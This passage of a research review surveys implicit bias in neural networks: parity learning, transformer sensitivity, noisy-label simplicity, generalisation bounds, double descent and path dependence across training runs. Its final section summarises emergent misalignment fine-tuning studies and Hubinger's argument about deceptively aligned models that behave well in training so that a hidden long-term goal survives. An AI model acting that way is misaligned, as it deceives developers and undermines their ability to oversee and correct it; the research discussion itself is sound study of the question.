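The same preference can help if the examples are suitably ordered. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on the inputs with at most one −1, then on those with at most two, and so on, so that each stage required terms of slightly higher degree. The network learned the parity of 30 bits this way. Without the ordering, it failed even with 100,000 examples. The architecture can therefore express the function and gradient descent can find it, but ordinary training on a random sample does not find it in any practical time.

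### Sensitivity in transformers

For transformers, researchers often measure simplicity by sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a single input is the number of bits that, when flipped one at a time, change the output. For example, flipping any bit of 110 changes its parity, so parity has sensitivity 3 at that input. The majority function outputs 1 for 110, and only flipping the first or second bit changes that, so its sensitivity is 2. At 111, parity still has sensitivity 3, but majority has sensitivity 0 because no single flip changes its output.

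The difference in sensitivity between parity and majority grows with input length. For 101 bits, parity has sensitivity 101 at every input. Majority's sensitivity averages about 8 and is zero at 84 per cent of inputs.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that transformers with random weights almost never express a function that is sensitive at every input, once the inputs are long enough. Attention averages over positions, so changing one bit out of $N$ moves the average by only about $1/N$. Layer normalisation can magnify the change, because it divides a layer's values by their spread, which may be tiny. But the spread is tiny enough only in a very small volume of weight space.

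For a transformer with $L$ layers of width $D$, the theorem states that with probability 1, at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

inputs of length $N$ have sensitivity zero, for all sufficiently large $N$. A function with fewer such inputs than this at arbitrarily long lengths takes up zero volume. The transformer must also separate the two answers by a fixed margin.

| Function of $N$ bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | Volume for long inputs | Training at moderate lengths |
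|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | $N$ | None | Zero | Fails |
| First bit | 1 | None | Zero | Succeeds |
| Majority | Order $\sqrt N$ | Most | Not known | Succeeds |

The second row is surprising because copying the first bit has a much lower average sensitivity than majority, yet the theorem rules out copying and leaves majority open. Transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit, so a function whose volume goes to zero as inputs grow longer can still be learned at the lengths people use.

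With 6 layers of width 512, the formula gives about $N^{37.6}$ insensitive inputs. There are only $2^N$ inputs in total, so the formula cannot hold for inputs shorter than about 310 bits. Kövér and colleagues also treat layer normalisation with a small positive constant added to the variance, as in most implementations. In that case, every transformer gives the same answer to all sufficiently long inputs. But with a constant of $10^{-5}$ and two layers, their bound on the effect of one bit is of order $10^{10}/N$, which is too large to restrict the function at ordinary input lengths.

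The experiments are more relevant to practice than the theorem. Under four random initialisations, the transformers' sensitivities were concentrated near zero, more strongly than the theorem requires. The concentration is not just due to insensitive functions being common, because a function chosen uniformly at random has about a 37 per cent chance of having no input of sensitivity zero. The preference persisted after training, and transformers trained on parity did not reach its sensitivity. The theorem excludes parity only for long inputs and random weights. At moderate lengths, the evidence is that training failed to find it.

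Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, object that average sensitivity does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs. They prefer to measure how stable the output is when noise is applied to all the inputs at once. Training with a term that rewards this stability made transformers generalise about 35 per cent sooner on tasks that included sparse parity, where the answer depends on only a few of the bits.

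### Noise that makes a simpler function the better fit

The parity experiments used clean inputs. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on noisy ones. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each input bit with probability $p$ before training. The network then had to predict labels for clean strings.

The best predictor for corrupted inputs can be simpler than the function that produced the labels. Suppose the label is $x_1$ AND $x_2$, and each input bit is corrupted with probability $p = 0.3$. When the network receives 11, the original was also 11 with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so the better guess is 0. The better guess is also 0 for the other three inputs. A network that minimises its errors on this data should therefore always answer 0, and more corrupted data would not change that.

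Peters and colleagues proved that the same thing happens on average for random functions of many bits. With 100 bits and $p = 0.2$, their formula gives the best predictor an average sensitivity of about 34, compared with 50 for the original function. Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, since each is its own best predictor.

Transformers did well on those exceptions compared with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. When the task was to find the majority value of 5 bits hidden among 20 or 40, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. But across 3,200 experiments with random functions of a few bits, transformers usually failed to learn the original function, even though their accuracy on noisy data was nearly the best possible.

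That failure could come from the data alone. To isolate the preference for simplicity, Peters and colleagues looked for a function that is almost as good on corrupted data as a simpler alternative. Their choice depends on 8 bits out of 14 and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of the eight are 1. At $p = 0.2$, the two candidates compare as follows:

| Rule | Outputs 1 when the number of ones is | Average sensitivity | Error on corrupted inputs |
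|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 3 or 4 | 3.5 | 38.0% |
| Best predictor | 2, 3 or 4 | 2.6 | 37.6% |

The transformers moved towards the simpler rule. The LSTMs learned neither that rule nor the original function, because they memorised the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the original function, though only when the strength of the term was within a narrow range. Transformers can therefore represent the function, and gradient descent can find it.

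The simpler rule is also slightly more accurate on corrupted data, so the experiment does not completely isolate the preference for simplicity. With enough of that data, a learner without that preference would also choose the simpler rule. Rewarding sensitivity usually failed when the difference in error was large, as for the majority of 4 bits at $p = 0.32$.

### Parity again, with a simpler network for comparison

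In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. With 20 bits, there are 184,756 possible halves. Each clean example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so a little over 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right half. If a network fails with thousands of clean examples, the cause is therefore its training rather than a lack of data.

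Transformers handled noisy labels better than fully connected networks did, but they had trouble learning parities of many bits, even with plenty of data and training time. The fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, whereas Paren found that extra data could make transformers worse. With a fixed number of training steps, a larger set of distinct examples slowed the transformers' learning so much that they ended with lower accuracy. In one comparison, he doubled the width and the number of steps but raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, which cut the passes over each example from 320 to about 21, and the results got worse.

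Accuracy on the training set also stayed low in these runs, so the transformers had not yet fitted the data, rather than having fitted it with a simpler function. When Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the amount of data, the effect shrank, and transformers could learn somewhat larger parities. At least part of the difficulty is therefore that transformers learn parities slowly.

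The comparison between architectures is less reliable. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with a lower learning rate and two regularisers the other networks lacked, weight decay and dropout. Paren chose the sizes so that both architectures would succeed on some parities and fail on others, and a different choice might change which architecture looks better.

### The unused half of the image

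The best-known case of a neglected feature is an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020), described in Yunis's thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Every image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph. One class paired a zero with a car and the other a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify every image. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph with one from the other class did not change their predictions. Using larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training or a combination of several networks did not fix this.

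This is gradient starvation in an extreme form. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the digit would classify them too.

Yunis got a small fully connected network to use the photograph by blocking what it had learned before:

1. Train the network until it converges.
2. In each weight matrix, find the three input directions with the largest singular values, and store them as the columns of a matrix $V$.
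3. Restart from new random weights. At every step, replace the gradient $\nabla W$ of each matrix by $\nabla W(I - VV^\top)$, and project the weights in the same way, so that the new network cannot use the stored directions.
4. After training, add the new network's top three directions to $V$ and repeat.

In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were detectors for the digits zero and one. Replacing the digit with one from the other class raised the error to nearly 100 per cent, while swapping the photograph made no difference. In later rounds the first layer detected increasingly fine details of the digits, and eventually features of the photograph. Swapping the photograph then caused errors on more than 60 per cent of images.

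Two other interventions failed to make the network use the photograph. One was training with Muon, which gives weaker directions relatively more weight. The other was treating each weight matrix as one long vector before projecting, which probably failed because in so many dimensions a new solution is almost orthogonal to the old one anyway.

So the architecture can use the photograph, and gradient descent will learn to use it if the easier solution is unavailable. But Yunis had to destroy most of the information about the digit first, which is a drawback if the digit is also useful. The method also failed to scale to larger image classifiers. Yunis trained a simple classifier on their internal features for a related task. It reached 30.4 per cent accuracy with features from ten networks trained in successive rounds, against 29.8 per cent with features from ten ordinary networks with different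 random starts. Yunis suspects that the later networks learned the same features in a rearranged form. Penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations worked better on images, but not in language modelling.

### How much data makes a complex feature worth learning?

In the digit-and-photograph data, the easy feature is always right. Usually a shortcut is right only most of the time, and then the amount of data can decide whether a network goes beyond it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for when this happens. They treat learning as compression: to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible, one first describes a prediction rule $p$, then the labels with the help of that rule. Leaving out the part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost for $N$ examples is

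$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label because the rule's predicted probabilities differ from the true ones. The first term is paid once and the second for every example, so a complex rule becomes worthwhile when there are enough examples to repay its longer description.

Suppose there are three rules for recognising water birds. One looks only at whether the background is water. Another looks at the bird itself. The last also works out from small details where the photograph was taken, and uses what is known about the birds there. With invented costs, the totals in bits are:

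| Rule | $L$ | $D$ | 1,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 10,100 | 500,100 |
| Bird | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | **2,000** | 51,000 |
| Bird and location | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** |

The background rule gives the shortest total description of the data up to 2,000 examples, and the bird rule does from 2,000 to 180,000. Beyond that, the rule with the shortest description relies on details that may mislead the network in a new place. More data therefore improves a network's predictions in new surroundings at first but may later make them worse.

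Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured MNIST digits, training networks to tell low digits from high ones. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark in the last column of pixels was reliable in training, but using it required memorising many arbitrary patterns. They report that, as the amount of training data grew, trained networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

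The formula also shows which features more data can recover. For the joined images, $D$ is zero for both the digit and the photograph, so no increase in $N$ can offset the photograph's longer description. The same is true of $x_1x_2$ when $x_1$ is always 1. With corrupted inputs, the simpler rule also has the smaller $D$, so more data increases its advantage. In all these cases, learning the missing function requires different data or a change to the training procedure.

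Parity fits this account less easily. If the language already includes parities, specifying which 10 of 20 inputs matter takes about 18 bits, and the rule then saves a full bit on every label. An ideal compressor would adopt it after about 18 examples, whereas transformers can fail to learn parities from thousands. Marty and colleagues allow $L$ to depend on the learner and estimate it by prequential coding, which adds up the bits needed to encode each new label after training on the earlier ones. Measured this way, parity is complex for a transformer because a transformer learns it slowly. This makes the account more accurate, but it also means that part of the measured complexity is difficulty of training.

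## Does a preference for simple functions explain good predictions on new data?

Among functions that fit the data equally well, training favours ones that are simple by several measures. This preference alone does not explain why networks predict well on new data. In the three-bit example, training a single unit ends at "first bit" even if the true function is "majority", and the unit then predicts poorly. The explanation also needs a reason why the true function is simple in the sense that training favours.

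Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that most accounts of deep learning do not explain why a preference for simple functions should lead to good predictions on new data, and that the word "simple" makes this omission hard to notice.

### What the classical theorems reward

Classical learning theory does connect simplicity with prediction, but it concerns the simplicity of the whole set of functions from which the learner chooses. Suppose we fix a set of $N$ functions before seeing any data, and then draw $m$ independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the set that fits all the examples has an error rate on new data of at most

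$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 0.1 per cent. The guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the functions are, so a thousand functions made by flipping coins have the same guarantee as a thousand short formulas. A set of functions that look simple can also be too rich for any guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves $\sin\alpha x$, which have only one adjustable number but can match any labels on arbitrarily large sets of well-chosen points.

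The theorem holds whether or not the world is simple. If no function in a small set is close to the truth, probably none will fit the training data, and the training error will be high. Large networks can fit even random labels, so a low training error doesn't show that they have found a function close to the truth.

Label noise makes the difficulty worse. If a tenth of all labels are flipped at random, a function that fits every training label still gets at least 10 per cent of new labels wrong. No theorem can therefore prove that the gap between its training error and its error on new data is less than 10 points, however many training examples there are. Yet some models fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, which is called benign interpolation.

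### Double descent

In the classical view, test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe experiments by Belkin and colleagues (2019) in which test error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, once the model was large enough to fit all the training data. This pattern is called double descent.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces it with a linear model in which every input feature is the label plus independent noise. Gradient descent from zero finds the least-squares solution or, if there are more features than examples, the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. The middle column below gives the expected squared error after training on 20 examples when the labels and the noise both have variance 1. The last column gives the error when the features are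 independent and the label equals the first feature. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in both problems.

| Number of features | Every feature is a noisy copy of the label | The label equals the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | Infinite | 0 |
| 30 | About 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 100 | About 0.015 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | About 0.004 | 0.98 |

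With 20 features, exactly one solution fits, and its weights are sometimes enormous, which magnifies the noise. With 1,000 features, the smallest-norm solution spreads its weight over all of them, so the noise averages out. In the last column, spreading the weight is a mistake because the first feature should have a weight of 1, but with 1,000 features it gets only 0.02 on average. Gradient descent favors small-norm solutions in both problems, and whether that helps depends on how the labels are generated.

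### Calling a property simplicity

Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in many explanations of benign interpolation. Researchers identify a property of the solution that training selects, such as a small norm, smoothness or a short description. They call this property simplicity, and take for granted that simpler solutions predict better. Belkin, for instance, described choosing the smoothest function that fits as "a very pure form of Occam's razor".

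The classical theorems do not support the last step, because they apply to small sets of functions, whereas these explanations rely on the simplicity of one function in a huge set. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. They argue that, without one, using the familiar name makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an established principle.

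Another difficulty is that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. Suppose we recode the three bits so that the first new bit is the majority value and the other two identify the original bit that disagrees with it, if any: 00 for none, 01 for the third, 10 for the second and 11 for the first. Each input gets a different code, so no information is lost.

| Function | In the original bits | In the new bits |
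|---|---|---|
| First bit | The first bit | The first bit, reversed if the other two are both 1 |
| Majority | The value that at least two bits share | The first bit |

Changing the code used to describe two functions can reverse which one has the shorter description. The training examples don't determine which code to use, so a preference for short descriptions is incomplete until someone chooses a code, and that choice is part of the learner's bias.

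### A guarantee for a single function

There is a theorem that seems to answer the critique directly. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* traces it to work by McAllester in the late 1990s. Before seeing the data, we give each function $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, with a total of at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function that fits all $m$ examples then has an error of at most

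$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{m}$$

The proof is short. A function with error above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If we set $\varepsilon$ to the limit above, this last bound equals $\delta P(h)$. Summing over all functions shows that the probability that any function whose error exceeds its own limit fits the data is at most $\delta$. Giving $N$ functions equal probability recovers the classical result.

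If the prior gives a function with a 1,000-bit description a probability of $2^{-1000}$, and the function fits 10,000 examples, then its error on new data is at most about 7 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. This guarantee holds regardless of how many other functions the network could have expressed or how training found this one.

However, the theorem holds for any prior, including one that favours complicated functions. We could give half the probability to a single function made by flipping coins. If that function fitted all 10,000 examples, the limit on its error would be 0.05 per cent, but it would almost certainly not fit them, so the theorem would be useless in practice. If the same prior gave our 1,000-bit function a probability of $2^{-20{,}000}$, the limit on its error would exceed 100 per cent, although its actual error would not have changed.

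The bound is therefore informative only when a function with a fairly high prior probability fits the data, which the theorem does not guarantee. With 10,000 random binary labels, the chance that at least one function with prior probability $2^{-1000}$ or more fits is at most $2^{-9000}$. When such a function does fit, the labels must have a structure that the prior favours.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the connection between bounds of this kind and prediction depends on an assumption about the learning problem. That seems right as an objection to the explanation, but it may understate what the theorem shows. Because we can check whether a function fits the data, we can trust its predictions without assuming that the world is simple. The theorem cannot explain why a function with a short description fits the data.

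The choice of language also has a limited effect. For general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of a function's shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, changing the language moves the limit by at most 7 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 0.07 points with a million. No similar result bounds how much norms or smoothness can change under a different parameterisation.

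### Does existing theory already cover deep learning?

Wilson thinks that a preference for simple functions does explain good predictions on new data, and that benign interpolation and double descent never required a new theory of generalisation. In his view, a learner should be able to express almost any function but have a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some functions that doesn't rule out the others. He illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 15 and a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. Over a range of dataset sizes and target functions, the penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as a polynomial of degree 2 and an unpenalised one of degree 15. Its preference comes from an explicit penalty, but Wilson argues that large networks have a similar preference built in.

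To apply the theory to a trained network, he uses a version of the bound that allows training errors:

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}$$

The prior gives a network that compresses to a file of $C$ bits a probability of about $2^{-C}$. With 50,000 examples and a one-kilobyte file, the bound on test error is the training error plus about 24 percentage points. With a 100-kilobyte file, the bound is useless. A useful bound therefore requires extreme compression, which is possible. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who proved with at least 95 per cent confidence that a network with millions of weights misclassified at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

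Bounds of this kind also distinguish real labels from random ones, which measures based on the whole set of functions cannot do. Wilson adds that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do, which would explain the second descent. He considers it an open question why larger networks compress more.

Wilson makes a good case that the success of large networks does not contradict existing theory. But his recipe requires the file size of an already trained network, so it does not predict which networks will compress well. He also cites the early guess-and-check results to argue that good predictions do not require the optimiser's bias. In the later measurements described above, however, gradient training kept an advantage.

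### A prior made of random weights

The prior could instead be the probability that random weights express a function. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, used this idea to prove a bound for guess and check. Let $p$ be the probability that one random draw expresses the true function. Guess and check then needs at most about $1/p$ draws on average, so it effectively chooses from a set of about $1/p$ functions, all drawn without reference to the data. To get an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

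$$m > \frac{\ln\frac1p + 3\ln\frac2\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Pakman and colleagues describe a similar analysis by Berchenko (2024) of what he calls a "naive algorithm", which is equivalent to guess and check.

Buzaglo and colleagues then showed why $p$ can be fairly large even in a very wide network. Suppose each weight takes one of four values, including zero, and a "teacher" network with 100 inputs and 5 hidden units produces the labels. The learner has one hidden layer of 1,000 units and no biases, so it has 101,000 weights. It copies the teacher if the 500 weights going into five of its units and all 1,000 outgoing weights have the right values, which means zero for 995 of the outgoing weights. The other 99,500 weights can take any value, because they feed into units that have no effect on the output. So $p$ is at least $4^{-1500}$, and about 42,000 examples are enough for an error below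 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. A bound based on counting every network the learner can express would require 2.8 million examples.

This explains how treating all weight settings equally can strongly favour functions that need few units. But it assumes that a narrow teacher exists, which is again an assumption about the world. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that the bound would account for ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only if a teacher with about 159,000 weights could label the images perfectly, and they cannot check whether such a teacher exists. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient descent, which may not find functions with the same probabilities as random draws.

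### Are real data simple?

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A no-free-lunch theorem by Wolpert (1996) shows that every learner gets exactly half of the unseen inputs right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs with two classes. The tied vote among the eight three-bit functions is a small example of this.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are very different from a uniform sample of labellings. Almost all bit strings are incompressible, and fewer than one in $10^{29}$ can be shortened by 100 bits. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, counting both the size of the compressed network and the bits needed to correct its predictions. The labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried took far fewer bits than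 random labels would.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a preference designed for one kind of data helps with another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These images have none of the spatial structure that convolutional networks exploit. The networks still predicted well, and a bound on their test error, based on their compressed size, was close to the actual error. The researchers conclude that real datasets from very different fields tend to have short descriptions, and that neural networks also favor solutions with short descriptions.

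This is the kind of evidence the explanation needs, because compressibility is a measurable property of the data, but it does not show why the data are compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that "the world is simple" is a satisfactory answer, because the main evidence for it is the success of machine learning, which is what it is meant to explain. One alternative they consider is that people produce data with simple patterns through the way they choose, measure and classify things. Another is that the explanation differs between fields, and here they cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who attribute the success of networks on photographs to particular statistical regularities of natural images.

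Some evidence supports a field-by-field explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks was nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, including some with tabular data. These findings are compatible with Goldblum's results, because a preference can beat guessing by a wide margin without being the best one for the task.

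### Good predictions without a preferred kind of solution

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) shows that an algorithm can predict well even when no useful description of its preferred solutions exists. The paper studies a version of SGD for convex losses that uses each of $T$ examples once and averages the weights over the run. A standard theorem guarantees that, if the weights stay within distance $B$ of zero and no gradient is longer than $\rho$, the expected loss on new data is at most $B\rho/\sqrt T$ above the best possible within that distance. With $B = \rho = 1$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01. The proof follows the steps of the algorithm and does not rely on the solution being simple.

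Dauber and colleagues then asked whether a regulariser could also explain the result. Their basic construction has two weights and a loss that is zero on the half-line of points $(a, 1)$ with $a \ge 0$. Away from the half-line, the loss is half the squared distance to it, but with distance defined so that

$$\text{length}^2 \text{ of } (x, y) = x^2 + xy + y^2$$

From (0, 0), gradient descent with small steps first moves up and to the right, then straight up, and stops at about (0.19, 1). The solution closest to the starting point in Euclidean distance is (0, 1). If the loss instead uses Euclidean distance to the full line through these points, gradient descent ends at (0, 1).

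Both points have zero loss in both problems, so a regulariser that explained both runs would have to give both points the lowest value of any solution. But a strongly convex regulariser, such as the squared distance from a fixed point, is always lower halfway between two points of equal value, and the halfway point also has zero loss. So no strongly convex regulariser explains both runs.

Dauber and colleagues constructed data distributions for which no strongly convex regulariser works, even if a different one is allowed for each distribution. They proved a weaker result for other kinds of regulariser. On one distribution, whichever regulariser we choose, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that many solutions score as well as SGD's on both training loss and the regulariser. The set of these solutions is so large that a learner restricted to it could fit the data perfectly on some other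 problem and still predict badly. Knowing the regulariser would therefore not be enough to explain why SGD predicts well.

These are artificial convex problems, and SGD uses each example only once, whereas networks usually train on the same examples many times. The results also require enough weights relative to the number of examples. With few weights and many examples, keeping the weights within a fixed distance of zero guarantees good predictions, whichever solution the algorithm selects.

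## Do different training runs end at the same behaviour, and what does this mean for AI alignment?

Path dependence is the sensitivity of a trained model's behaviour to training details such as the random seed, the order of the data or small changes in settings. We can predict from one run how similar runs will turn out if path dependence is low. If it is high, implicit bias only narrows down the possible outcomes, and details that nobody chose deliberately determine which one occurs.

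A strong bias does not guarantee low path dependence. In a three-layer diagonal network, each weight of the linear model is a product of three numbers. If every training input is (1, 1) with label 1, any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit. When the three factors of each weight start out equal, with $w_1$ at 0.0000010 and $w_2$ at 0.0000008, gradient flow keeps the difference $w_2^{-1/3} - w_1^{-1/3}$ at its starting value of about 7.7, so training ends near (0.9985, 0.0015). Swapping the starting values swaps the final weights, which changes the output on the new input (1, 0) from 0.9985 to 0.0015. Most starts this small lead to a nearly sparse solution, so the bias toward sparsity is strong, but a tiny random difference between the starting weights determines which feature the network uses.

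Low path dependence does not require a preference for simple functions either. The table of eight weights that starts at zero ends at "first AND second" on every run because training never changes the unlabelled entries.

### Fine-tuned models with equal test scores

The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning, training an already trained model further on a narrower task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all used the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the output classifier and the order of the training examples.

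On new examples from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. A model would score zero if it judged that a sentence implies any other sentence built from the same words.

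The variation was concentrated in one of the test's six main categories, and the models behaved fairly consistently on the other five. The 100 runs therefore show low path dependence on most inputs and high path dependence on one kind. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the models using sentence structure and those matching words lie in separate basins of the loss. If so, a little more training would probably not make the two groups converge.

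D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They varied the pretraining as well, pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each copy 20 times per task. To test for gender stereotypes, they measured how strongly each model associated a profession with women and compared this with the share of its workers who are women.

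| Task | Range of scores on ordinary test data | Correlation between the model's gender associations and employment figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% (accuracy) | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Accuracy on these tasks was only weakly related to how stereotyped a model was, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08. This suggests that good performance didn't require the stereotype, since otherwise every accurate model should have learned it to a similar degree. The pretraining seed also mattered on the pronoun task, where models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to resemble each other.

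Some differences between runs are only noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 would remain with unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. This means about 7 per cent of the smaller model's variance was real, compared with 86 per cent of the larger model's. A spread of 66 points is far too wide to be noise of this kind.

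### Language models trained repeatedly from scratch

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model share most of their training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) instead compared language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

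The runs were alike by most measures. Their accuracy improved at about the same stages, and the linguistic information in their internal representations developed along similar paths. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, were outliers in final accuracy, and they were also the only two with sudden spikes in the loss.

Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

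Agreement may peak early because the runs are still computing their simplest functions, consistent with the order of learning described earlier. But small models get many questions wrong, and two models that are both guessing will disagree even if they have not learned different strategies. Kappa cannot distinguish disagreement due to guessing from disagreement due to different strategies. The suite also contains no model above 410 million weights.

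### Changing the optimiser or the schedule

Changing the training method can matter more than changing the random seed. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate the next day. Average normalised error ranged only from 0.575 to 0.591 across the twelve combinations of architecture and optimiser, and ordinary linear regression had an error of 0.575.

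To separate the optimiser's effect from the seed's, the models in each comparison started from identical weights and trained on identical batches. In eleven of twelve comparisons, predictions from the two optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs of either one. The exception was a transformer trained with Adam and with Muon. Predictions from different optimisers differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent of it.

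This can happen because share prices are noisy. If a forecast differs from the best possible one by a tenth of the typical error, its squared error is only about 1 per cent higher, so the two have almost the same loss. But when Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to rank shares, portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns differed by up to 58 per cent in the amount of trading they required.

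In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a more worrying kind of variation, in emergent misalignment, but did not find it. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a language model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles, hoping that one schedule would teach the advice without the broader harm.

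Other language models graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared pairs of runs and looked for the largest amount by which the run with the lower training loss outscored the other.

| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the original work on emergent misalignment | 24 | 16.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 |
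| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Questions designed to test for harmful answers | 24 | 14.4 |
| Questions designed to test for harmful answers | 320 | 1.5 |

The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows, which suggests that most of it was noise. Runs with lower training loss were generally less aligned, whatever the schedule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same broad effect. All the runs started from the same model, and fine-tuning only added small low-rank updates to its weights. Averaging over many questions could also hide a difference confined to one type of question, like the one McCoy and colleagues found.

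Path dependence therefore varies with the training procedure and the behaviour in question, so it makes little sense to ask whether neural networks in general have it. The largest differences between runs appear in behaviour that the training loss does little to determine.

### Different reasons for the same good behaviour

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A model could behave perfectly in training for several reasons, and developers could not tell which from its behaviour. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that implicit bias would then determine which kind of model results. He assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want, and compares three kinds of model.

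| Kind of model | Why it behaves well in training | What its goal must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Its goal is the training objective itself | The whole objective |
| Corrigibly aligned | Its goal is to find out what the developers want and do it | A reliable way to identify what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | It has some other long-term goal, and behaving well lets that goal survive training | Any long-term goal |

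He makes the argument twice, because he is unsure how path dependent training is. (He leans slightly towards low path dependence, citing grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues.)

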